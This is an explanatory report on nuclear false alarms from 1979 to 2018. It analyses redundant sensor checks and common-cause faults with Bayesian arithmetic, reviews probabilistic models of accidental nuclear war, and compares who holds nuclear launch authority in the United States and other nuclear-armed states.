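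Accounts of the order and timing of these steps, and of Petrov's reasoning, depend heavily on memory. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, cautions on the website Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2022) that the popular version, in which Petrov's judgment averted a full-scale nuclear war, may not be correct, though he does not claim to know what happened. He has also called it unlikely that Petrov prevented a strike single-handedly. Petrov could not launch anything himself, and a report that the attack was real would have gone to more senior officers, who had their own reasons for doubt and would soon have had the radar evidence. Nobody can now establish how they would have responded.

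### The Norwegian rocket, January 1995

In January 1995 scientists launched a large research rocket from Norway to study the northern lights. Global Issues' *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019) reports that the rocket looked like an attack on Russian radar screens and that President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear command system was activated. By most accounts, officers realised within minutes that the rocket was not heading for Russia. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice had not reached the radar crews. No official Russian chronology is public, so the exact timing and the advice Yeltsin received are uncertain.

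Unlike the other four alarms, this one came from equipment that had correctly detected a real rocket. An infrared satellite with a view of the launch would have confirmed the detection. Only the rocket's path, or knowledge of the planned launch, could show that the rocket was harmless, so states later worked on launch notifications.

### Hawaii's public alert, January 2018

On the morning of 13 January 2018, phones and broadcasts across Hawaii carried a warning that a ballistic missile was approaching, with the words "THIS IS NOT A DRILL". No sensor had detected a missile. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American phone and broadcast networks, traced the alert to a drill that went wrong in its *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency*. The night and day shifts had misunderstood each other, and the officer who sent the alert claimed to have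 mistaken the drill for a real attack. According to Next TV's *FCC*, a news report on the preliminary findings, investigators were unsure whether to believe this.

Nothing stopped the alert before it reached the public. Staff realised the mistake very quickly, according to the FCC, but the state's emergency agency had no plan for correcting a false alarm. It took 13 minutes to announce the error on social media and 38 minutes to send a correction through the alerting system. A missile from Russia could have reached the United States in less than 38 minutes. *Hawaii False Missile Alert* (McGinnis, 2018), an FCC official's testimony to the Senate, describes widespread panic, which the delay made worse.

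After the false alarm, Hawaii's emergency management agency required two people to send an alert. A second officer who knew about the drill would have stopped the message, but one who had also misunderstood the handover might have approved it. The new rule also did not speed up corrections, which needed a prepared message and someone with the authority to send it. The agency had no part in decisions to use nuclear weapons, so the incident is evidence about drills, alerts and corrections rather than about NC3.

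### Did the checks work?

Brown's memo on the 1979 alarm concluded that "the systems worked as designed". Hart and Goldwater similarly concluded that in June 1980 the equipment had produced false information, people had recognised it, and the country had not been close to nuclear war. The record supports them on this point. Nobody called a missile attack conference or asked the president for a decision, and officers doubted the data within minutes because they could see what the sensors were reporting. In the meantime, they took measures to keep aircraft from being caught on the ground, but did not begin a retaliatory strike.

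The political scientist Scott Sagan disagrees with the officials who found this reassuring. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), he treats the alarms as "normal accidents", which complex systems produce however carefully people run them. According to the National Security Archive's summary, Sagan argues that the false warnings were symptoms of deeper design problems and could have ended worse in other circumstances, and that officials blamed a chip or an individual's mistake instead of examining the organisation.

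Safety measures caused some of the false alarms. In 1979 the false data came from a test of the warning computers. In 1980 it came first from messages sent to show that the communication lines worked, and then from an attempt to find the fault behind the first alarm. The Hawaii alert came from a drill. Each activity was meant to make warning more reliable, and each required people or machines to handle something that looked like an attack.

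Luck also helped officers dismiss the false warning. Only eleven weeks before the chip failed, the Soviet Union had launched missiles near the Kuril Islands, and NORAD could not at first rule out that one of them threatened North America. If the two events had coincided, officers checking NORAD's false numbers against the satellites would have found real Soviet launches. They might still have noticed that the numbers didn't match, but they would have lost their simplest reason for dismissing the warning, which was that the satellites showed no launches.

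There is also evidence that staff improvised. When a radar in Oregon reported a submarine-launched missile in October 1979, the rules technically required the Pentagon's duty officer to start a conference that would have included Brzezinski, Brown and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (Odom, 1979) records that the staff considered this but did not do it straight away. Their restraint was sensible, but it departed from the procedure, so it does not prove that the procedure worked.

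Sagan's charge that officials failed to learn is only partly right. NORAD did not keep records of false data caused by equipment faults until June 1980, although its spokesmen thought such faults occurred two or three times a year. A White House memo published by the National Security Archive opposed a study of the warning system partly because it could lead to "debates we cannot win". But the Air Force built the test site, and NORAD did not launch fighters in June 1980, as it had in November 1979. No threat assessment conference took place from 1981 to 1983. However, the repairs mostly dealt with faults that had already occurred, and the chip failed in a part of the system that the first repairs had not covered.

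The dispute over how close the United States came to disaster is partly about the meaning of "close". GAO testified in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions", which seems to contradict the Senate report. Many steps remained before a launch, as Hart and Goldwater stressed. But bomber crews had twice started their engines because of false data, and the Soviet Union could have noticed. When journalists asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers might respond with their own alert, an unnamed official could only express hope that Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones.

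The cases also give little support to the idea that any one check is enough.

| Alarm | Did separate sensor data contradict it? | Did the attack itself look wrong? |
|---|---|---|
| NORAD, 1979 | Yes, within about a minute | Not at first, because the test data imitated a mass attack |
| NORAD, 1980 | Yes, once staff compared the displays | Yes, the numbers changed at random |
| Soviet satellites, 1983 | Only later, when the radars stayed clear | Yes, five missiles seemed too few |
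| Norwegian rocket, 1995 | No, the rocket was real | Partly, since it was a single rocket not heading for Russia |
| Hawaii, 2018 | Nobody compared the alert with sensor data before sending it | No, the public saw an ordinary warning |

Officers had several ways to catch an error, but in some cases only one or two could have worked. Petrov's main reason for doubt would not have helped in 1979, because the screens showed the kind of barrage he expected from a real attack. Comparing sensors showed that the 1979 alarm was false, but it would not have shown in 1995 that the rocket was harmless.

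### Learning only from alarms that ended well

Nobody launched a weapon in any of the five cases, but little can be inferred about the risk from so few. Suppose that each serious false alarm has the same probability *p* of leading to a mistaken launch, and that the alarms are independent. The chance that *n* alarms all end without a launch is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* were 45 per cent, there would still be a 5 per cent chance that five alarms led to no launch. For the six threat assessment conferences that Marsh counted between 1977 and 1983, the chance of no launch would be 5 per cent if *p* were 39 per cent. The true risk was probably far lower, but the evidence for that has to come from how the system works rather than from the number of alarms that ended without a launch.

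If minor events are counted too, the 999 conferences about possible threats in the same years would put the limit at about 0.3 per cent per conference. At the 1983 rate of 255 conferences a year, that would still allow about three mistaken launches every four years. Most of the minor events were also easy to dismiss, so they are weak evidence of how officers would handle a convincing false alarm.

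If a false alarm had caused a full-scale nuclear war, there might be no historians left to record it, so researchers would tend to find a record of harmless alarms whether the risk had been high or low. But a single mistaken launch or a small exchange would have left plenty of people to investigate. The absence of any such launch is therefore some evidence of safety, though not enough for a useful numerical estimate of the risk.

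A record of false alarms also cannot show whether the same people would have recognised a real attack. Brzezinski (1978), in *Questions From Your NMCC Visit*, told Carter that there had been seven false alarms since 1960 and that NORAD had stated "no" confidence that there was an attack each time. Officers who could tell true warnings from false ones would have produced this record, but so would officers who never believed any warning in peacetime. Hart and Goldwater noticed confusion in the command posts after staff had identified the June data as false, and asked whether the staff could have dealt with a real attack that followed such errors.

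The list of alarms is incomplete. The public did not learn of a minor false alert on 28 May 1980, six days before the chip's first major failure, until the National Security Archive published a memo about it in 2012. Blair wrote that American warning failures continued after 1980 without triggering alert measures. The famous alarms tend to be those in which aircraft took off, someone told a journalist, or a participant later described what happened. Because American records are relatively open, the United States looks more prone to error than countries that publish nothing.

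The 1979 alarm alone proves that test data could reach a live warning display, and that officers with direct sensor data could expose such an error within minutes. It doesn't prove that they would do so during a crisis, when an attack would seem more plausible. The Union of Concerned Scientists argues that an error may eventually occur under conditions that lead the people in charge to believe it. Of the five alarms, the one in 1983 probably came closest to such conditions, and Petrov still doubted the warning. That is encouraging, but it was one officer's decision, known largely from his own account.

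## How much protection a second check gives

In 1979 and 1980, American officers exposed false warnings by comparing one source of information with another. The value of such a comparison depends on how often each source is wrong, whether a single fault could make both wrong, and how likely an attack was before either reported anything. The real error rates of warning sensors are secret. Strategic Command grades its theatre warnings on ten measures of effectiveness, but according to Hayes, all ten are blacked out in the released instruction. A worked example therefore has to use invented numbers.

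### What one alarm means, and what two mean

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for updating a probability when new evidence arrives. It is simplest in terms of odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false. When an alarm sounds, either there is an attack and the sensor has detected it, or there is no attack and the sensor is wrong. The chance of a detected attack is P(attack) × P(alarm if attack). The chance of a false alarm is P(no attack) × P(alarm if no attack). Dividing one by the other gives the new odds:

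odds after the alarm = odds before the alarm × [P(alarm if attack) ÷ P(alarm if no attack)]

The term in brackets is the likelihood ratio. It measures how much more likely an alarm is during an attack than at other times.

Suppose, for illustration, that the odds of a real attack at a given moment are 1 to 100,000. Each of two sensors detects 99 per cent of attacks and gives a false alarm once in every 1,000 occasions when there is no attack. The likelihood ratio is 0.99 ÷ 0.001, or 990. An alarm from one sensor raises the odds to 990 to 100,000, which makes an attack only about 1 per cent likely, because attacks are much rarer than false alarms.

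Two sensors are independent if a mistake by one doesn't make a mistake by the other more likely. A second alarm from an independent sensor multiplies the odds of an attack by 990 again, to about 9.8 to 1, or a 91 per cent chance. If the second sensor gives no alarm, the chance falls to about 1 in 10,000, because the absence of an alarm is about 100 times less likely during an attack than at other times. This applies only once the missiles should be in the second sensor's view.

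In a crisis, an attack is more plausible even before any sensor reports one. If the starting odds are 1 to 1,000, the same readings imply a much higher probability of attack than they would in calmer times.

| Reports from two independent sensors | Chance of attack, starting odds 1 to 100,000 | Chance of attack, starting odds 1 to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| One alarm, nothing yet from the other | 1% | 50% |
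| One alarm, the other silent when it should have detected the attack | 0.01% | 1% |
| Two alarms | 91% | 99.9% |

Paté-Cornell and Fischbeck, in *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack*, apply the same reasoning to the American warning system. They define probability as a degree of belief, which is hard to avoid for nuclear attack because there is no record of past attacks from which to calculate a frequency. The starting odds are therefore the least certain number in the calculation. A leader who overestimates them a hundredfold will overestimate the odds of attack by the same factor after every alarm.

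Even a 91 per cent chance that an attack is real, or odds of 9.8 to 1, may not justify launching. Suppose a mistaken launch would be *R* times as bad as failing to launch promptly during a real attack. Launching does less expected harm than waiting only if the odds of a real attack are greater than *R* to 1. At 9.8 to 1, a president should launch only if a mistaken nuclear war would be less than 9.8 times as bad as losing the chance to fire the silo missiles. Most people would presumably set *R* much higher, since the submarines could still retaliate. In *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, Blum and Paté-Cornell study a similar choice at an earlier stage, when an intelligence analyst must decide whether to warn a leader now or wait to learn more.

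### When one fault trips both sensors

A common cause is a single fault that makes two supposedly separate checks fail together. Suppose that a tenth of the first sensor's false alarms have a cause that also trips the second. After a false alarm from the first sensor, the chance of a false alarm from the second rises from 0.001 to 0.1 + (0.9 × 0.001), or about 0.101. The second alarm then multiplies the odds of an attack by 9.8 instead of 990, and the probability of an attack after both alarms is about 9 per cent instead of 91 per cent.

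Improving the second sensor would hardly help. If it never gave a false alarm of its own, its likelihood ratio would rise only from 9.8 to 9.9, because shared faults cause almost all the remaining risk. In general, if a fraction *b* of the first sensor's false alarms also triggers the second, the second alarm cannot multiply the odds by more than 1/*b*. Even if only one false alarm in 100 has a shared cause, the chance that two alarms are genuine is 47 per cent. If one in 1,000 does, the chance is 83 per cent.

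In 1987, Ashton Carter, a physicist who later became secretary of defense, made the same point without numbers. According to *NC3 Is There a Ghost in the Machine* (2018), a set of slides from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, Carter thought that redundant sensors were very unlikely to give false reports at the same time, but that a shared failure mode could make the system defeat itself.

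Satellites and radars rely on different physics, but a fault in a computer, power supply or building that both depend on can still affect both. Hayes cites testimony by General Robert Kehler, then head of Strategic Command, about the command's old headquarters. Its computers needed all three cooling units to work, and there was no backup, so if one stopped, staff had to start shutting down computers. Burst water pipes in December 2010 and January 2011 caused serious outages and displaced staff for days. Adding computers would not have helped, because they would have needed the same cooling.

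When satellites and radars both detect a harmless rocket, their agreement adds almost nothing to the evidence that it is a weapon. This affects the calculation in the same way as a shared fault, even though the equipment is working. Someone trying to provoke a war would also look for a point where one intrusion could set off both alarms. The chance of a shared cause would then depend on the intruder's skill, so records of past accidents would be a poor guide to that chance.

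People who suspect a shared fault also interpret a second alarm differently. Marsh suggests that officers who have dismissed one alarm would take another as further evidence of a system failure. That inference is reasonable if the two sensors often fail together, but in a real attack it could lead officers to dismiss the confirmation they were waiting for.

### The price of agreement

Requiring both sensors to report an attack means missing more real attacks. If each sensor independently detects 99 per cent of attacks, both detect 0.99 × 0.99, or about 98 per cent, so the share of missed attacks doubles from 1 to about 2 per cent. If false alarms are also independent, requiring both sensors reduces them from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million. But if a tenth of each sensor's false alarms have a cause that also triggers the other, the rate falls only to about 1 in 10,000, while the share of missed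 attacks is still about 2 per cent.

In practice the sensors also have to agree on where the missile came from and where it is going. This makes it less likely that two unrelated errors will look like a confirmation, but sensors can disagree about a real launch too. Marsh notes that if a satellite and a radar place the same launch in different spots, the system may display two launches, and that debris can make four or five missiles look like 30.

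A *k*-of-*n* rule requires at least *k* out of *n* sources to agree. If each source independently raises an alarm with probability *p*, the chance that at least *k* do so is the sum, for every *i* from *k* to *n*, of

C(*n*, *i*) × *p*ⁱ × (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ

where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* sources from *n*. Setting *p* to 0.99 gives the share of attacks that the rule detects, and setting it to 0.001 gives the rate of false confirmations.

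| Rule | Attacks detected | False confirmations |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor alone | 99% | 1 in 1,000 |
| Either of two | 99.99% | 2 in 1,000 |
| Both of two | 98.01% | 1 in a million |
| Any two of three | 99.97% | 3 in a million |
| All three | 97.03% | 1 in a billion |

A system with three independent sensors and a two-of-three rule produces fewer missed attacks and fewer false confirmations than a single sensor, because it has more evidence. Compared with two sensors that must agree, it greatly reduces missed attacks but triples a very small rate of false confirmations. Marsh writes that it is impossible to reduce one kind of error without increasing the other, which is true when a stricter or looser rule is applied to the same evidence, but not when a single sensor is replaced by this system.

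NORAD once used something close to a two-of-three rule. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) quotes Blair's account that NORAD gave equal weight to infrared satellites, ground radars and strategic intelligence. Strategic intelligence was a general judgement, made before any launch, of how likely an attack was. Positive indications from any two were enough for a high-confidence assessment.

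In calm times the intelligence would be negative, so both kinds of sensor had to report an attack. In a crisis the intelligence could be positive before anything happened, and then a report from either kind was enough. With the illustrative error rates, this would raise the rate of false high-confidence warnings two-thousandfold, from 1 in a million to 2 in 1,000, with no change in the sensors. By Blair's account, a sensor outage could also count as the second vote in a crisis if NORAD presumed that an enemy had caused it. Russian officers may have had similar latitude. A book edited by Podvig, which Barrett and colleagues also quote, reports that they could send a missile-attack signal on radar data alone, though perhaps with stricter criteria and a longer tracking time.

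Bayes' rule supports taking an alarm more seriously in a crisis, but not to this extent. In the example, one alarm in a crisis means a 50 per cent chance of attack, which few people would call high confidence. Counting intelligence as equal to a sensor makes sense only if the intelligence distinguishes real attacks from false alarms as well as the sensor does.

The same arithmetic applies when people vote. Suppose three officers each have a 10 per cent chance of believing a particular false alarm. If they judge independently, the chance that all three believe it is 1 in 1,000. Now suppose that half the time they in effect share one judgement, because they are looking at the same display or deferring to the most senior of them. The chance that all three believe the alarm rises to about 5 per cent, fifty times higher. Adding more officers who behave the same way cannot reduce the chance below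 5 per cent.

### Can extra checks make things worse?

So far, an extra check has added some safety, but less than expected. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, argues that an extra check can also do harm. The paper is about guards at American nuclear facilities. Many experts wanted more of these guards after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

One danger, which Sagan calls common-mode error, is that any guard could use their access to the site to help thieves. If one guard in 1,000 were willing to do so, a force of ten would have about a 1 per cent chance of including at least one such guard, and a force of 100 about a 10 per cent chance. A second danger is social shirking, in which guards watch less carefully because they expect others to be watching. A third is overcompensation, in which managers who feel safer take greater risks.

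All three could affect nuclear warning. An added check brings new equipment and messages that can fail, as NORAD's line checks did in 1980. Shirking can make two people less reliable than one. An officer working alone might accept 5 per cent of false alarms as real. If two officers each relax because the other is there, and each accepts 25 per cent, both will accept about 6 per cent, even if their errors are independent.

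Overcompensation is harder to measure, but Marsh's thesis shows how it might begin. Marsh concludes that because double false alarms are rare, a president who waits for both kinds of sensor "can be virtually assured of making the correct response decision". A government that believes this has less reason to give up the option of launching before warheads arrive. If confidence in the second sensor makes leaders ten times as likely to launch on a double alarm, that cancels the benefit of having a tenth as many double alarms.

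The evidence for these effects is limited. In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) used a computer simulation to test adding guards to a simple security system. The results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses, including the one about common-mode error. A simulation can show that the argument is consistent, but not how often real guards behave this way. In *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn suggests further drawbacks, such as guards no longer feeling like valued members of a team, and cites interviews as evidence that such problems occurred at some American nuclear power plants after 2001. But Bunn also points out that these arguments show only that the size of a guard force needs careful thought, not that more guards would bring no substantial benefit.

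Engineers take a similar approach to machines. Because identical backups tend to fail together, they try to diversify them, using different physical principles, software and suppliers so that one design flaw cannot affect every channel. They also separate the channels by giving each its own site, power and communication lines, and they keep test data away from live displays. They test that each channel works and look for faults that can spread from one channel to another.

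However, testing for rare shared faults takes a long time. To be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one false alarm in 100 has a shared cause, engineers would need about 300 false alarms from one sensor with no matching alarm from the other. To show that fewer than one in 1,000 does, they would need about 3,000. Hayes describes reliability estimates for how crews receive and carry out orders, but no comparable public figure exists for how often satellites and radars give false alarms together.

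A different kind of check has an advantage over another of the same kind because it can catch errors that the existing sensors share. If radar operators mistake a harmless rocket for an attack, another radar would add little, but a phone call about the planned launch could reveal the mistake.

### Models of accidental nuclear war

Several researchers have tried to estimate how likely a false alarm is to start a war. Marsh's thesis describes an early model by Bernard Bereanu, which treated the American and Soviet warning and launch systems as a single interlocked system. In this model, a false alarm on one side would automatically trigger that side's launch system, then the other side's warning and launch systems. Marsh objects that people judge the data at every step and that separate computers handle warning and launching.

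Marsh compared two launch policies. "Launch on warning", as Marsh defined it, allowed the president to launch after one family of sensors had reported an attack. "Launch under attack" required reports from both satellites and radars. Marsh treated the six threat assessment conferences of 1978 to 1980 as false alarms and put their rate at one a year, although the record covers seven years. At that rate, the average time to an accidental war under launch on warning could be as short as one year. Marsh called this a lower bound because a false alarm would also have to last long enough to persuade the president.

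Under a launch-under-attack policy, two false alarms would have to overlap for at least three minutes, the minimum time Marsh allowed for launching. With a missile flight of 30 minutes, the second would have to begin within 27 minutes of the first. Marsh assumed that false alarms follow a Poisson process, meaning that they arrive at random and independently, at a constant average rate. At one false alarm a year, the chance that the next arrives within 27 minutes is 27 divided by the 525,600 minutes in a year, or about 0.00005, so such an overlap would occur on average once every 19,467 years. For submarine missiles, the window is nine minutes and the average interval is 58,400 years.

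Marsh regarded these figures as minimums, partly because two false alarms might come from the same family of sensors, but this holds only if false alarms are independent. If one in ten false alarms affected both families, a double false alarm would occur about every ten years; if one in 1,000 did, about every 950 years. A shared cause in one false alarm out of 19,467 would halve Marsh's ICBM figure, and six recorded alarms are too few to rule that out. Marsh also assumed peacetime, and acknowledged that sabotage and the spread of nuclear weapons would raise the risk.

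*Accidental Nuclear War* (Wallace, Crissey and Sennott, 1986) reached a much more alarming result for a crisis. Its model of the warning and launch sequence suggested that leaders would have almost no time to decide unless they adopted launch on warning, and the paper cited evidence that both superpowers expected to adopt that policy in a serious crisis. The paper concluded from NORAD's data that about half of lengthy crises would produce a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack.

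In this approach, protection depends crucially on whether officers can resolve an alarm before time runs out. If resolution times follow an exponential distribution with an average of *y* minutes, the chance that an alarm is still unresolved after *w* minutes is e^(−*w*/*y*). This distribution implies that an alarm that has already lasted ten minutes is as likely to be resolved in the next minute as a new one. Barrett and colleagues make the same assumption and say that it rests mainly on mathematical reasoning rather than data.

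In a rough calculation, the chance of failing to resolve an alarm in time depends heavily on the time available. At the 1983 rate of 255 conferences a year about possible threats, a 30-day crisis would include about 21. Barrett and colleagues put the most likely average resolution time at 3.5 minutes. For American decision time under launch on warning, they used best guesses from Wallace's team of 20.25 minutes for ICBMs and 3.25 minutes for submarine missiles. If every alarm looked like an ICBM attack, the chance that at least one would not be resolved in time would be about 6 per cent. If every alarm looked like a submarine attack, it would be almost 100 per cent. An estimate of 50 per cent falls within this range, but the range is too wide to support it over almost any other estimate.

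An unresolved alarm causes a war only if it leads someone to launch. Citing conversations with insiders, Wallace told Peace Magazine in 1986 that a single unsubstantiated warning could cause a war in certain crisis conditions if leaders already had some reason to expect an attack. Marsh had criticised earlier work by Sennott and Crissey for counting every conference about a possible threat as a false alarm and for assuming that retaliation would be automatic if an alarm lasted too long. The 50 per cent figure is better read as the chance of a dangerous situation than as the chance of war.

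Barrett and colleagues combined parts of both approaches in a fault tree, a diagram that traces an accident back to the events that could produce it. Their model included ordinary false alarms and nuclear terrorist attacks that look like a missile strike, in both calm periods and crises. For each path, they multiplied the yearly rate of the triggering event by the probability of each further failure needed for a launch. They added the results to get a total yearly rate *x*, which makes the chance of war in a year 1 − e^(−*x*). Most inputs were uncertain, so they repeated the calculation 10,000 times, each time drawing a value for each uncertain input from a range.

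| Input | Value used | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a US–Russian crisis each year | 0 to 6%, most likely 2% | Hellman's counts of past crises; 2% counts only the Cuban missile crisis in 50 years |
| Rate of false alarms | NORAD's yearly counts for 1977 to 1983 | Real American data, also applied to Russia and to later decades |
| Chance that leaders launch on a serious false alarm in calm times | 0 to 100%, average one third | One case, the Norwegian rocket of 1995 |
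| The same chance in a crisis | 0 to 100%, all values equally likely | No cases |
| Share of false alarms that look like ICBM rather than submarine attacks | 0 to 100%, all values equally likely | A guess |
| Chance that a nuclear terrorist attack looks like a missile attack | 0 to 100%, all values equally likely | A guess, which they call "somewhat arbitrary" |

The model's average estimate of the chance of inadvertent nuclear war was 2 per cent a year, and the median was 0.9 per cent. The 90 per cent range ran from 0.02 to 7 per cent. If the annual risk stayed constant, the chance of war over 50 years would be 1 per cent at the bottom of that range and 97 per cent at the top. In a version of the model where leaders never believe an alarm in calm times, the average annual risk fell to 1 per cent. Terrorism contributed little to the risk. The inputs that mattered most included the time available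 for a decision, the number of threat assessment conferences and the chance that leaders would launch.

The average of one third in the table comes from the method rather than from anything known about leaders. For events that had never happened, Barrett and colleagues first treated every probability from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely. After *n* cases without the event, this gives an average probability of 1/(*n* + 2), which is a half with no cases and a third with one. Someone who first assumed that leaders would almost never launch on a false alarm would calculate a much lower risk of war from the same history.

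The false-alarm data also do not fit the model's definition of a threat assessment conference. The model assumes that a second sensor system has corroborated the first, but in Marsh's account of the six conferences, no sensor site confirmed the threat. The model therefore probably overstates how often two sensors falsely agree. The error partly cancels out, because the model also uses the number of past conferences to estimate how likely one is to lead to a missile attack conference. Counting more conferences that did not lead to one lowers that estimate.

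Barrett and colleagues advise giving less weight to specific values than to ranges and trends. Their comparisons of safety measures are probably more useful than their estimate of the total risk. If both countries credibly kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, the median risk would fall from 0.9 to 0.3 per cent a year, because leaders would have more time to resolve alarms. If both secretly lowered their alert levels half the time, it would fall to 0.5 per cent. The second result follows almost directly from the assumption that nobody would launch during periods of lower alert.

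History provides only a weak test of the model. Barrett and colleagues calculated that 37 years without an inadvertent war would rule out, at 95 per cent confidence, only a yearly risk above about 8 per cent. Their estimate is close to that of Martin Hellman, an engineer who put the risk of nuclear war from all causes at around 1 per cent a year, but the two are not independent, because Barrett and colleagues took their crisis rate from Hellman's work. Hellman argues in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* that such methods can reveal overlooked paths to war as well as estimate its probability, but that applying them in depth to nuclear deterrence needs much more research.

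Barrett's *False Alarms, True Dangers* found that the United States did not appear to use any method consistently to assess the risk of inadvertent war. A later paper, *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018), models more routes to war and draws on 60 historical incidents, but does not estimate a probability.

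## Who must agree before nuclear weapons are used

A false alarm that gets past every sensor and conference will still not start a war if the person who hears of it decides to wait. In the United States that person is the president, who can order the use of nuclear weapons without anyone else's consent, a power known as sole authority.

Sole authority began as a way to control the military. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) argues from declassified documents that President Truman had little part in the order to bomb Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The general who ran the bomb project drafted the order in July 1945, and the secretary of war and the army chief of staff approved it. Truman took control of any further use that August. In 1948 the National Security Council adopted the rule that the president decides whether to use nuclear weapons, and the Pentagon reaffirmed it in 2024.

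### What happens on the call

The officer in charge of the Pentagon's war room manages the call. In most crises, officers would first bring in the defence secretary or the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who would ask for the president to be added if necessary. In a massive surprise attack, they would probably connect the president at once. The call starts as an emergency conference about the threat and becomes a "nuclear decision conference" when the president wants to discuss nuclear options. Some advisers may be out of reach, and the president can ignore those who join.

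The participants describe and assess the possible attack and explain the options. Most of the options come from a book that a military aide carries near the president. Planners keep the book up to date, and lawyers check the options in advance. President Carter found an early version too dense for a quick decision, so the military reduced it to a list that a former aide compared to a breakfast menu.

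The president can also wait, consult allies or ask for an option that isn't in the book. Planners could plan a strike with a few weapons fairly quickly, but they would not have time in a crisis to design a new one with hundreds. Pranay Vaddi, a former arms control director at the National Security Council, suggested in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that AI could recommend options too.

The president's advisers cannot veto an order to use nuclear weapons, and according to the Congressional Research Service, neither the military nor Congress can overrule it. General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told Congress in 2021 that the chairman is in the "chain of communication" but not in the chain of command. On the call with the president, the chairman helps authenticate the order and makes sure the president understands its implications.

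### Questioning or refusing an order

American officers must obey legal orders and refuse illegal ones. Under the law of armed conflict, a strike must be militarily necessary, distinguish between military and civilian targets, and avoid civilian harm out of proportion to its military purpose. General Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that an officer who received an unexpected order should ask the president for more information rather than simply say no. If no attack is under way, there is time to ask. The Congressional Research Service expects such questions to change an order more often than they lead to a refusal.

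It is less clear who would ask them. Knight-Boyle expects the senior officer in the war room and the head of Strategic Command to do so, because they can see the warning data. *How to limit presidential authority to order the use of nuclear weapons* (Gronlund, Wright and Fetter, 2018) doubts that anyone in the war room has the job of judging whether an order is lawful, since the war room's task is to encode and send orders. *Loose Cannons* (Blair, 2020) describes a command system meant to enable nuclear use quickly rather than block it. Kehler found it implausible that senior officers would carry out an illegal order without question, but would not call it impossible.

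Officers further down the chain of command know too little to judge a launch order. A missile crew underground can't tell whether the president is responding to an attack, and crews learn in training to presume that orders from above are legal. Lewis and Tertrais cite reports that American submarine captains are expected to make contact if a launch order seems out of place, and at least one captain has said that he would insist on a justification in peacetime.

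The legal check is weakest in wartime. Greg Weaver, a former official whom Knight-Boyle also interviewed, would consider a strike that killed 7 million Russian civilians proportionate if the president's advisers could show that it would save 170 million Americans. Advisers can make such claims more easily during a war, when the claims are also harder to test. Weaver is not very worried about a president who goes mad on an ordinary day, but he sees little protection against one who behaves erratically during a war.

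Senior officials have twice tried to add a check of their own. In 1974 James Schlesinger, the defence secretary, was worried about President Nixon's behaviour and reportedly told the military to bring any launch order to him or the secretary of state first. Around the end of President Trump's first term, General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told officers to call him if they received one. Neither man had the legal power to stop an order, so an officer who received one would have had to choose between the president and the official who had asked to be told.

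### One person in the middle

Several people and sensors check the warning before it reaches the president, and several people check the order afterwards, but the president alone decides whether to give it. The Air Force uses the two-person rule so that nobody acting alone can make a mistake or do something unauthorised with a nuclear weapon (Wellerstein, 2018, *Two-man rule*), but no such rule applies to the president's choice.

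Lewis and Tertrais distinguish the authority to use nuclear weapons from the physical ability to do so. The two-person rule divides the ability among several people so that nobody can launch without the president, but it leaves the authority with the president alone. A president might believe a false alarm and order a launch. Doubling the number of launch crews would not make this less likely to end in a launch, because crews check whether the order is genuine, and this one would be. Better sensors would reduce the risk because fewer false alarms would reach the president.

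When a president decides to use nuclear weapons first, there may be no attack for satellites and radars to confirm, so the checks on attack warnings may not matter. In that case, the only remaining safeguards are the advisers' influence and the officers' willingness to object.

### Other nuclear states

Lewis and Tertrais compared the nine nuclear-armed states in 2019 and found no standard model for deciding to use nuclear weapons. Countries with prime ministers tend to emphasise collective decisions, even where the prime minister can legally decide alone, while presidential systems tend to treat the decision as one person's.

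| Country | Who decides | Whose agreement is needed | How good the public evidence is |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | The prime minister | No public rule gives another minister a veto, though Lewis and Tertrais expect a collective decision | Good on who has authority, weaker on how ministers would consult |
| France | The president | No known second consent | Good on who has authority, weaker on procedure |
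| Russia | The president, under published doctrine | The defence minister and the chief of the general staff reportedly have their own command briefcases, but it is unclear whether either must confirm an order | Moderate, with much of the detail from former officers |
| China | The top leadership, probably through the Central Military Commission | Outsiders have thought the process collective, but this may have changed under Xi Jinping | Poor |
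| India | The political council of the Nuclear Command Authority, which the prime minister chairs | The council authorises use, but its voting rules are not public | Good on the institution, poor on how it would decide |
| Pakistan | The National Command Authority, a body of civilian and military leaders | Formally a collective decision, but the military's real weight is uncertain | Moderate on the institution, poor on how it would decide |

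A committee adds little protection if its members defer to the leader, which is why Xi's position matters. A British prime minister with sole legal authority might face more argument from ministers than a leader with such a committee would from its members.

Britain also has an unusual arrangement in case an attack destroys the government. Each prime minister writes sealed letters telling the submarine commanders what to do. The prime minister therefore decides in advance, without knowing who would attack or why, and the commander has to establish that the government is gone.

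Russia's answer to the same problem is Perimeter, a semi-automatic system for sending launch orders after an attack has killed the leaders or cut them off. Former Soviet officers have described how it works. The leadership switches it on in a crisis. Sensors then look for signs of nuclear explosions on the country's territory, and the system checks whether the links to the general staff still work. If the sensors detect explosions and the links have failed, a small crew in a protected bunker can launch rockets that broadcast orders to the surviving missiles.

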